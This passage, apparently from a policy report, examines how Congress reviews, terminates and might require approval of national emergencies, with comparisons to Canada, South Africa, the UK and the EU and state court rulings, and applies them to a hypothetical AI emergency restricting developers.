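Export controls offer a discouraging precedent. In August 2001 Bush declared an emergency to keep the export rules in force because the law behind them had expired. Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018, the Export Control Reform Act, which Commerce later used against Anthropic. Trump still renewed the 2001 emergency in August 2025. The renewal may be partly necessary, since Casey and Wilhelm noted in 2022 that certain controls related to weapons of mass destruction still depended on IEEPA. But a few leftover provisions have kept a whole emergency going for years after Congress dealt with most of the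 problem. When Congress replaces emergency rules with a statute, it could include the leftover provisions and end the emergency on the day the new rules take effect.

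## Review and termination votes in Congress

Section 202(b) of the National Emergencies Act provides that each chamber of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending an emergency within six months of its declaration, and again every six months while it lasts. For the 51 emergencies now in force, that would mean about 100 reviews a year in each chamber, but Congress holds almost none of them.

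When the House debated the bill in September 1975, Representative Romano Mazzoli of Kentucky told members that they were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with emergencies.

### A review that nobody has to hold

The Congressional Research Service searched for public records of these reviews and found two early ones, both about President Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee met in two consecutive six-month periods, and each time its leaders wrote to the president that a resolution to end the emergency was not warranted. The committee's chairman, Frank Church, had led the Senate investigation that produced the Act. The service found no sign that Congress or its committees discussed ending an emergency between November 1980 and October 2005.

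Skipping a review has no consequences, whereas missing a renewal notice ends the emergency. The wording of the review clause also lets a chamber "meet to consider a vote" without voting. Both chambers have come to treat the clause as permission to vote every six months if somebody proposes it. The Constitution lets each chamber set its own procedures, so either one can change or ignore the steps in the Act.

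### The power Congress lost in 1983

The original 1976 Act let the House and Senate end an emergency by concurrent resolution. Such a resolution needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president, who therefore cannot veto it. Congress put similar "legislative vetoes" into many laws of the 1970s, which let it give the president broad powers and still cancel particular uses of them.

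The Supreme Court ended this arrangement in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which concerned an immigration law that let either chamber overturn an executive decision to suspend a person's deportation. According to *Congressional Oversight, the Executive, and the Legacy of INS v. Chadha*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO, the justices held by 7 to 2 that such a vote is a legislative act, so it must pass both chambers and go to the president. A concurrent resolution ending an emergency passes both chambers but does not go to the president.

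In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, rather than a concurrent resolution to end an emergency. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, argued that it made little practical difference. He said that if Congress and the president disagreed, either kind of resolution would lead to the same impasse, and Congress would have to override a veto or cut off money. This was true after *Chadha*, when a concurrent resolution could no longer bind a president. Under the 1976 text, however, simple majorities in both chambers would have ended the emergency without the president's agreement.

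Nobody knows how often Congress would have used the original power if it had kept it. Dayton (2023), in *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system*, told a House subcommittee that Congress had never voted on a resolution to end an emergency before 2019. Congress therefore did not use the original, stronger power in the seven years it held it.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973, the model for the emergency procedure, still provides for concurrent resolutions, and Congress still votes on them. In June 2026 both chambers passed a resolution against the war with Iran, by 50 to 48 in the Senate. The White House said the resolution had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). The war continued, and on November 19 a concurrent resolution to withdraw American forces failed in the Senate by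 48 to 51, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026).

### How few members can keep an emergency alive

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. If every member votes, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, so either 34 senators or 146 representatives can sustain the veto. An emergency could therefore stay in force even if 66 senators and the entire House voted to end it.

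Absences further lower the number of votes needed to sustain a veto. When the Senate tried to override a veto in October 2019, only 89 senators voted, so 30 votes against would have defeated the attempt.

A president who has just declared or renewed an emergency will usually veto a resolution to end it, so Congress is most likely to succeed when the president is willing to let the emergency end. Congress has succeeded only once so far, with the 2023 resolution on COVID-19. The House passed it by 229 to 197, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and it became law because President Biden signed it.

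### The fast track and its gaps

*Chadha* did not affect the Act's timetable for termination resolutions, which is meant to stop committee chairs and party leaders from preventing a vote on them. Any member can at any time introduce a joint resolution to end an emergency. The resolution goes to a committee, which has 15 calendar days to send it to the full chamber.

If a Senate committee does nothing, it automatically loses control of the resolution. In the House, any member may move to take the resolution away from an inactive committee. The House debates that motion for 20 minutes and decides it by majority vote. Opponents can stop the resolution at this stage if a majority votes to table the motion, which disposes of it permanently.

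Once the resolution is out of committee, the chamber must vote on it within three calendar days. A simple majority is enough, even in the Senate, because opponents cannot filibuster the resolution and force its supporters to find 60 votes. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia, who challenged President Trump's energy emergency twice in 2025, said in the Congressional Record's *Terminating the National Emergency Declared with Respect to Energy* (2025) that a single senator from the minority party can force such a vote every six months.

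The resolution then goes to the other chamber, which has another 15 days in committee and three days for a vote. Obstruction is easier at this stage. If the second chamber amends the text, the Act sets deadlines for a conference committee to settle the differences, but sending the resolution to conference may take 60 votes in the Senate. The Act sets no deadlines for the more common method, in which the chambers pass amendments back and forth, or for a vote to override a veto.

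An amendment can also disqualify a resolution from fast-track consideration. In the 2019–2020 Congress, the House added language against antisemitism to a war powers resolution on Yemen. The Senate's parliamentarian reportedly found the addition unrelated to the resolution's subject, and the Senate had to start again with its own resolution.

The largest gap is that the Act lets either chamber set aside the deadlines by a recorded vote. The Congressional Research Service found that neither chamber has followed the statutory steps all the way through. The House usually writes a special rule for each resolution, and the Senate agrees on a timetable by unanimous consent.

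Even the full timetable might be too slow for an AI emergency. Two rounds of 18 days take 36 days, twice as long as Commerce's restrictions on Anthropic lasted, not counting time for a veto. Another problem is that every termination resolution up to early 2025 used the same one-sentence form, which ends the whole declaration. If a president attached AI measures to the 2015 cyber emergency, a member who objected only to those measures would have to propose ending the sanctions on foreign hackers as well. A narrower resolution might qualify for the fast track, but nobody has tested this.

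### The border emergency of 2019

Congress's first attempt to use the procedure may have worked without a vote. In October 2005 Representative George Miller introduced a resolution to end an emergency President George W. Bush had declared after Hurricane Katrina. Bush revoked the declaration 14 days later, a day before the committee's deadline, and Miller dropped the matter. We can't be sure that the deadline influenced Bush, but a president may prefer to revoke a declaration than make his party vote on it.

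On February 15, 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to pay for a wall that Congress had declined to fund in full. Eleven days later, the House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed on March 14 by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of two-thirds.

Six months later the Senate took up a second resolution, and both chambers passed it within three days. Trump vetoed it too, and the Senate fell seven votes short of overriding him, so the emergency continued.

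Dayton pointed out that under the original Act the emergency would have ended with the Senate's vote on March 14, 2019, less than a month after it began. That is probably right, although senators might have voted differently if the vote had been final. Some Republicans may have found it easier to object to the emergency because they knew Trump would veto the resolution.

### How the House stopped the calendar

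On March 6, 2025, Representative Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced resolutions to end the emergencies behind Trump's February tariffs on Canada and Mexico. According to the political newsletter Wake Up To Politics, this started an 18-day countdown to a vote.

The following week, the Republican majority stopped the countdown by adding a section to a resolution that set the terms of debate for a spending bill. According to the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, each remaining day of the 2025 session "shall not constitute a calendar day" for resolutions to end the February emergencies. Since the committee's 15 days could not run out, no member could move to take the resolutions away from it. Roll Call (2025) noted that supporters could still get a vote through a special rule or a discharge petition. But the majority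 controls special rules, and a petition needs signatures from more than half the House.

In April the House did the same for Trump's emergency over trade deficits, the basis for his worldwide tariffs, so that days through the end of September would not count toward the deadline for a termination vote. It then extended the block by 213 votes to 211, with three Republicans against, the magazine Reason reported. One of the three, Kevin Kiley of California, recalled in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Calendar Days* (2026) that party leaders had at first lacked the votes, and that the end date moved from March 31, 2026 to January 30 after they met with the holdouts.

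The House was probably within its rights under the Constitution's clause on procedures, and Democrats had done something similar. In 2019 a Democratic majority passed the first border resolution and, in the same rule, disabled the fast-track procedure for any later resolution on that emergency. In June 2021 it disabled the procedure for a Republican resolution on COVID-19. The sponsor, Paul Gosar of Arizona, introduced an identical resolution two days after that vote, and the House then blocked every resolution on the subject. The Republicans of 2025 went further mainly by delaying for longer a vote that might well have succeeded.

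On February 10, 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson tried to extend the block to July 31. Three Republicans joined every Democrat to defeat the extension, and the House voted on the Canadian emergency the next day. Meeks had waited just over 11 months for that vote, which the Act requires within 18 days.

### The tariff votes of 2025 and 2026

The Senate had no such block. In April 2025 it voted 51 to 48 to end the Canadian emergency. On April 30 it rejected a resolution on the worldwide tariffs in a tie vote, according to Roll Call's *Senate rejects resolution to stop tariffs in tie vote* (2025). In one week in late October it passed three resolutions, on Brazil, Canada and the worldwide tariffs. *Update on Tariffs* (2025), from the trade group ASA, lists the tallies. Four Republicans supported both the Brazil and Canada resolutions: Susan Collins, Mitch McConnell, Lisa Murkowski and Rand Paul. Thom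 Tillis joined them only on Brazil, Deseret News (2025) reported. None of these resolutions came to a vote in the House.

The House finally voted on February 11, 2026, and supported ending the Canadian emergency by 219 to 211. Six Republicans voted in favor and one Democrat voted against.

| Date | Emergency | Chamber | For–against | Votes needed to override a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Mexican border | House | 245–182 | 285 |
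| March 2019 | Mexican border | Senate | 59–41 | 67 |
| March 2019 | Mexican border (override) | House | 248–181 | 286 |
| September 2019 | Mexican border | Senate | 54–41 | 64 |
| September 2019 | Mexican border | House | 236–174 | 274 |
| October 2019 | Mexican border (override) | Senate | 53–36 | 60 |
| April 2025 | Canada | Senate | 51–48 | 66 |
| October 2025 | Brazil | Senate | 52–48 | 67 |
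| October 2025 | Canada | Senate | 50–46 | 64 |
| October 2025 | Worldwide tariffs | Senate | 51–47 | 66 |
| February 2026 | Canada | House | 219–211 | 287 |

The last column is two-thirds of the members who voted, rounded up. No vote in the table reached it.

Both chambers had now voted to end the Canadian emergency, but they passed different resolutions, so neither reached Trump. The House's version went to the Senate Finance Committee on February 12. Eight days later the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs. Once the tariffs had gone, few senators had much reason to care whether the declaration remained. Congress Docket's *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025*, a bill tracker, listed no further action on the House resolution as of June.

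Kiley's explanation of his vote is probably close to what Mazzoli had hoped for in 1975. Kiley set aside whether the tariffs were good policy, or even legal, and asked whether there was still an emergency over Canadian fentanyl. He said that Canada had spent $1.2 billion on the problem and appointed a fentanyl czar, and that by some estimates the amount crossing the border had fallen by 97%. He concluded that the basis for the emergency no longer appeared to exist. A supporter of the tariffs could have used the same figures to argue that the pressure was working and should continue. But Kiley's argument was at least about whether the emergency was over, and such arguments are rare in the annual renewal notices.

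### Did the procedure fail, or did members want these emergencies?

The simplest explanation for so few terminations is that most members of Congress wanted most emergencies to continue. On July 18, 2023, the House voted on resolutions to end five sanctions emergencies, over the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Iraq, Libya, Syria and Yemen. None got more than 30 votes, and at least 381 members opposed each one. Nobody had blocked these votes, and margins that wide are hard to explain by fear of a veto.

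A single senator can force a vote on ending a national emergency, but members have brought resolutions to the floor on only about a dozen of the roughly 90 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act. If many senators had objected to the others, at least one would probably have tried to force a vote.

This explanation fits the border and Canadian emergencies much less well, since majorities in both chambers voted to end them. The recorded votes may even understate the opposition. *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary on the February vote, argues that many House Republicans privately disliked the tariffs but saw no point in angering the president over a resolution he would veto. Trump threatened retribution against the Republican rebels within an hour of the vote. A month earlier, the House had failed to override his vetoes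 of two domestic bills because many Republicans switched sides, although both bills had originally passed with more than two-thirds support.

Members can also tire of votes that change nothing. Newsroom America's *Senate GOP Rejects Iran War Powers Measure* (2026), a summary of reporting by USA Today, quotes Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri as saying "It's time to bring the war to a close". But he voted against the November resolution, saying he mostly objected to the process. A veto-proof majority is hard to build if members who agree with a resolution stop voting for it.

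The termination procedure seems to have failed for the emergencies that Congress seriously disputed and made little difference to the others. The 1976 version would probably have ended the border emergency within a month, but it would have left nearly all the old sanctions programs in place. An AI emergency that restricted American developers would be more like the border and tariff cases. From January 2027 the new Democratic majorities should be able to bring a termination resolution to a vote quickly, but they would still need many Republican votes to override a Trump veto.

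The calendar-day rule suggests that some members had another motive, which was to avoid deciding at all. Republican leaders urged their members to wait for the Supreme Court, according to a news report posted by Rep. Neal's office (2026), and waiting was easy because the tariffs stayed in force meanwhile. If the emergencies had needed a vote of approval to continue, the same members could not have protected the tariffs by suspending the deadline for a vote.

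## Expiry unless the legislature approves

Under an approval requirement, an emergency ends on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to continue it, so the president's supporters must win that vote.

The requirement also makes it easier for opponents in Congress to end an emergency. At present, a president can keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 senators, enough to sustain a veto. If continuing an emergency took a new law, it would need a majority in each chamber. Fifty-one senators could then end an emergency that the president, the other 49 senators and the entire House wanted to keep. The president could not use the veto to stop them, because there would be no bill to veto.

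This arrangement also avoids the problem in *Chadha*, because the original statute sets the expiry date and each extension is an ordinary law that the president signs.

### Two bills in Congress

Representatives Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, introduced the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) on August 20. A House committee approved an earlier version in September 2024, according to Cohen's office (*Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026). Cohen also sponsors H.R. 3908, the *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025*, which has much of the same wording but is stricter in several places. Both bills will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January 2027.

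Under the June 2026 draft of the ARTICLE ONE Act, a new declaration ends after 30 calendar days unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution approving it. Each emergency power the president invokes has its own 30-day limit, so an executive order that added new powers five months into an emergency would need its own vote.

This rule would probably have ended the border emergency of 2019 after 30 days, since both chambers had voted to terminate it by then.

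A committee would have 10 days to consider an approval resolution before losing control of it. The draft limits Senate debate to four hours on whether to take up the resolution and 10 hours on the resolution itself. Without those limits, 41 senators could end any emergency by filibustering its approval. Either chamber could still change these procedures, as it can now, but a majority that blocked the vote would end the emergency instead of preserving it.

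The 30 days would keep running during a recess, although congressional leaders could call members back. If an attack or other emergency made it physically impossible for Congress to meet, the period would start on the first day Congress convened. That exception would not apply if the House could meet but not pass laws, as in October 2023, when it had no Speaker for three weeks. An AI emergency declared at such a time might lapse because the House could not vote to approve it.

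H.R. 3908 allows more time because it counts 20 Senate session days and 20 House legislative days. An emergency declared just before the August recess could last into October without a vote. A House legislative day runs from one adjournment to the next and can cover several calendar days, so the House has some control over the count. After the House stopped its own calendar in 2025, a limit in ordinary calendar days looks safer.

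Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, Congress could approve an emergency but reject some of the powers. An approval resolution lists the provisions of law that the president may use, and members can propose striking any of them. In an AI emergency, Congress could approve reports on security incidents without approving a halt to training if the two measures rested on different provisions. If both rested on the same provision, Congress would have to accept or reject them together.

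Both bills also state that an approval resolution does not grant or modify the president's statutory authority, so a court could still strike down an order that went beyond the underlying law, as the Supreme Court did with the tariffs.

### Renewal, the five-year limit and reports

After the first approval, the emergency could last up to a year from the declaration. To extend it, the president would have to publish a renewal order, and Congress would have to enact another joint resolution before the deadline. If Congress refused, the same president could not declare a new emergency over the same circumstances during that term.

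Early approval can make an emergency harder to end, a drawback the sponsors do not discuss. Once Congress has approved an emergency, it can end it before the anniversary only by passing an Act, which the president can veto. The ARTICLE ONE Act would also drop the fast track for termination resolutions on the emergencies it covers. Members who approved an AI emergency during the first alarm could be unable to end it for 11 months, even if the danger turned out to be small. H.R. 3908 keeps a fast track for these resolutions, but the president could still veto them.

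The ARTICLE ONE Act does not limit the number of renewals, whereas H.R. 3908 ends every emergency it covers after five years, even if Congress has approved each renewal. Nobody could then declare another emergency based on substantially the same circumstances, so a government that still needed the powers would have to get them through an ordinary statute. Five years is enough time to write one, but it is a long time in AI, so the yearly votes would matter more than the five-year limit.

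H.R. 3908 also sets end dates for covered emergencies that already exist. Those more than three years old, such as the one declared after September 11, would end two years after the bill became law, and newer ones would end after five. Some of the bill's other transition rules depend on the enactment date of a different bill, the Congressional Power of the Purse Act, from which the drafters seem to have copied them. Unless Congress corrects this, those rules might never take effect as intended.

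Both bills require the president to send Congress a report with each declaration and renewal. The report must describe the circumstances, summarize the planned actions, and estimate how long the emergency will last or state that no reasonable estimate is possible. A renewal report must also cover what officials did in the previous year. The president would then report on the emergency's status at least every six months under the ARTICLE ONE Act and every three months under H.R. 3908.

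These reports would contain far more than the present renewal notices. But neither bill requires exit criteria, which are conditions stated in advance that would show the emergency was over. A president could tell Congress in each report that the emergency's duration was impossible to estimate, which might well be true of an AI emergency.

The ARTICLE ONE Act would also extend the existing exceptions for pending cases and penalties to emergencies that lapse, so a developer that ignored an order could not escape a fine by waiting for the emergency to expire. Unspent money that officials moved under emergency powers would return to its original purpose, and the government's emergency contracts would end.

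### The exception for IEEPA

Both bills would keep emergencies that use only the sanctions law, IEEPA, under the present rules. Between 46 and 48 of the 51 emergencies in force are based on IEEPA, so the approval requirement would clearly apply to only three to five of the 51. It might apply to a few more, because an emergency loses the exception if the president also uses emergency powers from another law. H.R. 3908 is more lenient and lets a president add other sanctions laws, or a ban on foreigners entering the country, without losing the exception.

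Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, the president could still renew the national emergency over Iran for a 48th time without asking Congress, because that emergency rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Rep. Cohen, who introduced the bill with Rep. Roy, was referring to this emergency when he argued, in the Office of Congressman Chip Roy's *Rep. Roy & Rep. Cohen Introduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), that "An emergency declared during the Carter Administration should not still be in effect."

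One practical reason for the exception is to save Senate time. The ARTICLE ONE Act provides for a separate resolution on each emergency, with up to 10 hours of Senate debate. Forty-six sanctions emergencies could take up to 460 hours every year, mostly on programs that few members oppose. H.R. 3908 lets one resolution approve several declarations. With a similar rule, Congress could renew the uncontroversial sanctions together and debate the others separately.

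The exception also has a major drawback, because it covers emergencies that Congress has seriously disputed. Under either bill, Trump could have continued the emergencies behind his tariffs on Canada, Brazil and imports worldwide without Congress voting to approve them, because they relied on IEEPA.

Many AI measures would fall within the exception. The cyber emergency of 2015 and the investment emergency of 2023 both rely on IEEPA, and so would a new declaration aimed at foreign users of American models or foreign buyers of chips. A president who wanted emergency powers over domestic developers as well could declare two emergencies, and only the domestic one would be subject to a vote. Neither bill would have affected the June restrictions on Anthropic, because Commerce imposed them under an export law that requires no emergency declaration.

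### Approval rules in other countries

South Africa's constitution has one of the strictest rules. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. According to the text published by Acts Online, the first extension needs a majority of all the Assembly's members, and every later one needs 60%. In a chamber of 400, that means 201 votes the first time and 240 after that, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. *Chapter 2*, ICT Policy Africa's copy of the country's bill of rights, also requires a public debate before each vote.

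Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets ministers make emergency regulations without waiting for Parliament, but they must put them before it as soon as is reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them (section headed *Parliamentary scrutiny*). If Parliament is away for more than five days, the Act requires its recall. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days.

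The Act's section on duration lets ministers make new regulations when the old ones expire. When a parliamentary committee debated the bill, one member accepted that a government with a majority would normally win approval, but objected to repeated extensions. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2003) records the member's proposal to require a full Act of Parliament after the first period. Parliament had managed to pass an anti-terrorism Act between September 11 and the end of 2001. The final Act did not include that requirement.

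The European Union's Digital Services Act has a crisis mechanism for very large online platforms and search engines. It is closer to AI regulation than the other three because it targets technology companies. The European Commission can require these companies to take special measures when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, must first recommend this. The Commission can extend the measures by no more than three months, according to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

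| Law | First period | Further periods | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, constitution | 21 days | Up to 3 months each | National Assembly: a majority of members for the first extension, 60% for later ones |
| Canada, Emergencies Act | 30 days for public order, 60 for international, 90 for public welfare, 120 for war | Up to the same length again each time | Cabinet, but either house can end the emergency |
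| United Kingdom, Civil Contingencies Act | 30 days, or 7 days from presentation to Parliament without approval | New regulations, under the same limits | Ministers, with the approval of both Houses |
| European Union, Digital Services Act | A limited period | Extension of up to 3 months | European Commission, on the Board's recommendation |

The European Parliament has no vote on the crisis measures. The Commission must report to it and to the national governments every year, and again three months after the crisis ends. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* notes that lawmakers had removed the Commission's power to declare a crisis on its own, but finds that vague definitions still leave the Commission a great deal of power. Approval by regulators has some appeal for AI emergencies, because regulators may understand a technical danger better than most legislators. But they may find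 it easier to keep a precaution in place than to answer for lifting it, and voters cannot remove them from office.

Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) divides emergencies into four types. A developer losing control of a model might count as an "accident", and so as a public welfare emergency, which initially lasts up to 90 days. An attack involving another country might be an international emergency, which would let the cabinet regulate a whole industry for 60 days at a time.

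A Canadian declaration takes effect at once, but a minister must ask both houses to confirm it within seven sitting days. If either house votes no, the emergency ends that day. Later, 20 members of the House of Commons or 10 senators can force a vote on revoking the declaration. A majority in one house is enough to revoke it, and the cabinet cannot veto the result. The cabinet can continue an emergency more than once, but each time it must first review every order still in force and then ask both houses to confirm the continuation. Either house can strike an individual order from that request. In an AI emergency, members could keep a ban on publishing dangerous model weights while lifting a halt on training, even if both rested on the same legal power.

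The Canadian rule is slightly weaker than a strict approval requirement, because a declaration would stay in force until its first period ran out if Parliament never voted. But the Act also requires the government to pay reasonable compensation to people who suffer losses from emergency measures. In an AI emergency, that could mean paying a developer for a suspended model, which would give the treasury a reason to want the emergency to end.

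### Canada in 2022

For about three weeks in January and February 2022, protesters, many of them opposed to COVID-19 restrictions, blocked streets around Canada's Parliament with trucks. Other protesters blocked important crossings to the United States, including Windsor, Ontario, and Coutts, Alberta.

Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency on February 14, the first declaration under the 1988 Act. It banned certain public assemblies, restricted travel to them, and gave itself the power to compel towing companies to move vehicles. It also ordered banks to freeze the accounts of people taking part.

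The government asked the House of Commons for confirmation on February 17. Police began clearing central Ottawa the next day, and most of the streets were open again by the time the House voted 185 to 151 on February 21 to confirm the emergency. The Liberals had no majority and needed the New Democratic Party's support. The Conservatives immediately filed a motion to revoke the emergency.

The Senate began its debate on February 22. Several senators asked why the government still needed emergency powers after the blockades had gone. Trudeau revoked the declaration on February 23, before the Senate could vote. It had lasted nine days of a possible 30.

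The approaching vote may have hurried him, as a committee deadline may have hurried President Bush after Hurricane Katrina. But the protests were over, and the government might have revoked the declaration that week anyway. In either case, the Act forced ministers to defend the declaration in public while it was in force, which American presidents rarely have to do.

The Act also requires an inquiry, which must begin within 60 days of an emergency's end and report to Parliament within 360 days. Justice Paul Rouleau led the inquiry and published about 2,000 pages in February 2023. He concluded, "with reluctance", that the government had met the Act's very high threshold, and acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree. He criticized the account freezes because there was no procedure for removing people from them. A year later the government had still not responded to his recommendations,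 which the Act does not require anyone to follow.

The courts disagreed with Rouleau. In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that there had been no national emergency and that some of the measures violated constitutional rights. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld both conclusions on January 16, 2026 (*2026 FCA 6*). It found that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that there was a threat to national security or that existing laws were inadequate.

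Jain (2026), in *Canadian Courts Are Holding the Line on National Emergency Powers*, explains that the judges read "serious violence" in the Act to mean bodily harm or physical damage to property, so blocking infrastructure and hurting the economy were not enough. The judges also found that Ottawa had been short of police officers rather than legal powers. Police had dealt with the Coutts blockade under ordinary law before the declaration.

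If that reading stands, a Canadian government could not declare a public order emergency over AI just because a model threatened jobs or financial markets. It would need evidence of physical harm or another recognized security threat, such as sabotage, and would have to show that ordinary law was not enough.

The government told the Supreme Court of Canada that the lower courts had engaged in "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). Mosley had some sympathy with this complaint. He wrote that he might have supported using the Act had he been in the ministers' position, according to Canadian Lawyer's *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act*.

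The objection about hindsight matters for AI, where officials may have only a few days to interpret an alarming test result. But it is weaker on whether existing law was enough, because ministers could know at the time that police had cleared Coutts without emergency powers.

The Supreme Court agreed on October 22, 2026 to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals on issues raised by two civil liberties groups (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*). Its decision will come more than four years after an emergency that lasted nine days. Court review this slow can discourage a future government from declaring an emergency too easily, but it cannot end one that is under way. Canada relied on the short first period and the votes in Parliament for that.

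### Ackerman's rising majorities

A simple majority is a weak check when the government controls the legislature. Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a stronger one in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written in response to the September 11 attacks. The executive could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature met. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for about two months. Extending it for another two months would require 60% of the vote, the next two-month extension 70%, and every later extension 80%.

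Ackerman drew on South Africa's constitution but went well beyond its 60% threshold. He expected a government to win broad support just after an attack, when the case for emergency powers is strongest and fear is greatest. It would then have to persuade more of its opponents as the months passed. Most emergencies would end fairly quickly under this rule, and only a danger that nearly everyone recognized could justify a long one.

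Canada's government won its 2022 emergency vote with 55% of the votes, enough for the first extension under Ackerman's rising thresholds but not the second. If the protests had continued, those thresholds would have required the government to win opposition support to keep its powers beyond the spring.

The main objection is that a minority could end emergency powers the country still needs. In the US Congress, an 80% rule would let 21 senators, or 88 representatives, end them against the wishes of everyone else. Those members might doubt the danger, or they might demand something unrelated in return for their votes. An AI company that wanted an order lifted would have to persuade only 21 senators instead of 51, which is much easier.

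The rule also assumes that an emergency becomes harder to justify with time. This is often true after a terrorist attack, but an AI danger could grow as developers train better models or as more people learn to misuse existing ones. A fixed schedule would then require the largest majority when the powers were most useful.

A defender of the rule can answer that after emergency powers lapse, a simple majority can still pass an ordinary law to deal with the danger, and that the rising threshold gives it a strong reason to start writing one early. This answer is good in a parliamentary system but weaker in the United States, because most legislation already needs 60 votes in the Senate. Fifty-nine senators could be unable either to extend an AI emergency or to pass a law to replace it.

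South Africa's version reduces this risk because at least 40% of the Assembly must withhold support to end an emergency. In the United States, even a 60% rule would give 41 senators a power that the ARTICLE ONE Act was written to deny them. A simple majority with short periods would be easier to defend there, especially if Congress started work early on the permanent law.

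## How expiry dates are avoided

An expiry date is useful only if the powers end when it arrives. A government that wants to keep them can declare the same emergency again, ask the legislature to postpone the date, write the powers into permanent law, or use another statute that grants similar powers. Some of these moves are proper. Lawmakers can draft laws to prevent most of the others, but a few are hard to block without also blocking a response to a real danger.

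### Declaring the same emergency again

Michigan's Emergency Management Act of 1976 lets a governor act alone for 28 days. The governor must then end the emergency unless both houses of the legislature have approved an extension for a specific number of days. Governor Gretchen Whitmer declared an emergency over COVID-19 on March 10, 2020, declared a wider one on April 1, and asked for 70 more days. The legislature gave her until April 30.

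On April 30, Whitmer issued three orders. The first ended the emergency under the 1976 act, as the law required. The second stated that an emergency still existed under the Emergency Powers of the Governor Act of 1945, which has no time limit. The third declared a new emergency under the 1976 act, over the same pandemic.

Whitmer argued that she had to declare the emergency again because the 1976 act says a governor "shall" declare an emergency when she finds one, and the pandemic had not ended. All seven justices of the Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument in *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court* (October 2, 2020). They held that a governor can declare a particular emergency only once, because a power to repeat the declaration would make the 28-day limit "a nullity". They also rejected her claim that the limit was a legislative veto like the one in *Chadha*.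 The legislature had only limited how long she could act without its approval, not cancelled anything she did, and *Chadha* accepted time limits of that kind.

The court split 4–3 over the 1945 law. The legislature had passed it after riots in Detroit, and an emergency under it lasted until the governor declared it over. The majority struck the law down because it gave the governor very broad powers for an indefinite time, limited only by the words "reasonable" and "necessary". The three dissenters thought those standards were as precise as the subject allowed. If one more justice had agreed with them, Whitmer could have kept the emergency going under the 1945 law despite the 28-day limit in the newer one. A deadline therefore needs to cover every law that grants the same powers.

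Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, had a better argument. State law limits an emergency to 60 days unless the legislature extends it, and also lets the legislature revoke one early. Evers declared an emergency over COVID-19 on March 12, 2020, and it expired on May 11. *Fabick v. Evers*, a briefing for state legislators (Moore, 2021), lists four more declarations between July 30 and the following January, each citing changes in the pandemic. The legislature revoked the last of them on February 4, 2021. Evers issued another later that day, this time also citing a threatened loss of federal food benefits.

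Wisconsin Governor Tony Evers argued that his successive COVID-19 emergency declarations were not repeats because each new wave of infections was a new emergency. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him by four to three in *Fabick v. Evers* on March 31, 2021. The majority asked whether the declarations relied on the same "enabling condition", the fact that allows a governor to declare an emergency. It concluded that they did, because COVID-19 had been a constant danger for a year. Otherwise, the majority noted, a governor could always say that the risks were a little different from last month's to justify another declaration.

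The dissenting justices would have let a governor declare an emergency again when the facts had changed. The majority thought it reasonable for emergency powers to end while the danger continued, because the legislature could still pass laws to deal with a long crisis. But it admitted that deciding when a set of facts amounts to a new emergency "may not always be easy".

Telling a new emergency from an old one would often be harder with AI than with a virus. Wisconsin's law already covers human-caused threats to critical computer systems, so a governor could use it against AI-assisted attacks on hospitals. Suppose the governor did so because of one company's model, and two months later another company released a more capable one. A court could see a single danger from AI-assisted hacking, or it could see two. Developers release important models every few months, so a government that could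 treat each one as a new emergency could keep declaring emergencies indefinitely. But if the first declaration covered "AI" in general, a ban on repeating it might prevent a response to an entirely different threat from AI.

A law could reduce this problem by making each declaration identify the harm, how AI is causing it, and the systems involved. After an emergency lapsed, the executive would need the legislature's approval to declare another over substantially the same danger. The executive could act alone only for a few days, and only on facts that arose after the lapse. The release of a new model would not be enough, but evidence that the model had a dangerous capability earlier ones lacked might be.

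The ban would also need quick court review. Whitmer's disputed emergency lasted five months before the Michigan ruling, and the Wisconsin ruling came eight months after Evers's first repeat declaration. The Wisconsin court observed that a 60-day emergency will usually expire before an appeal is over. A judge would need to rule within days to have much effect on an order halting a training run.

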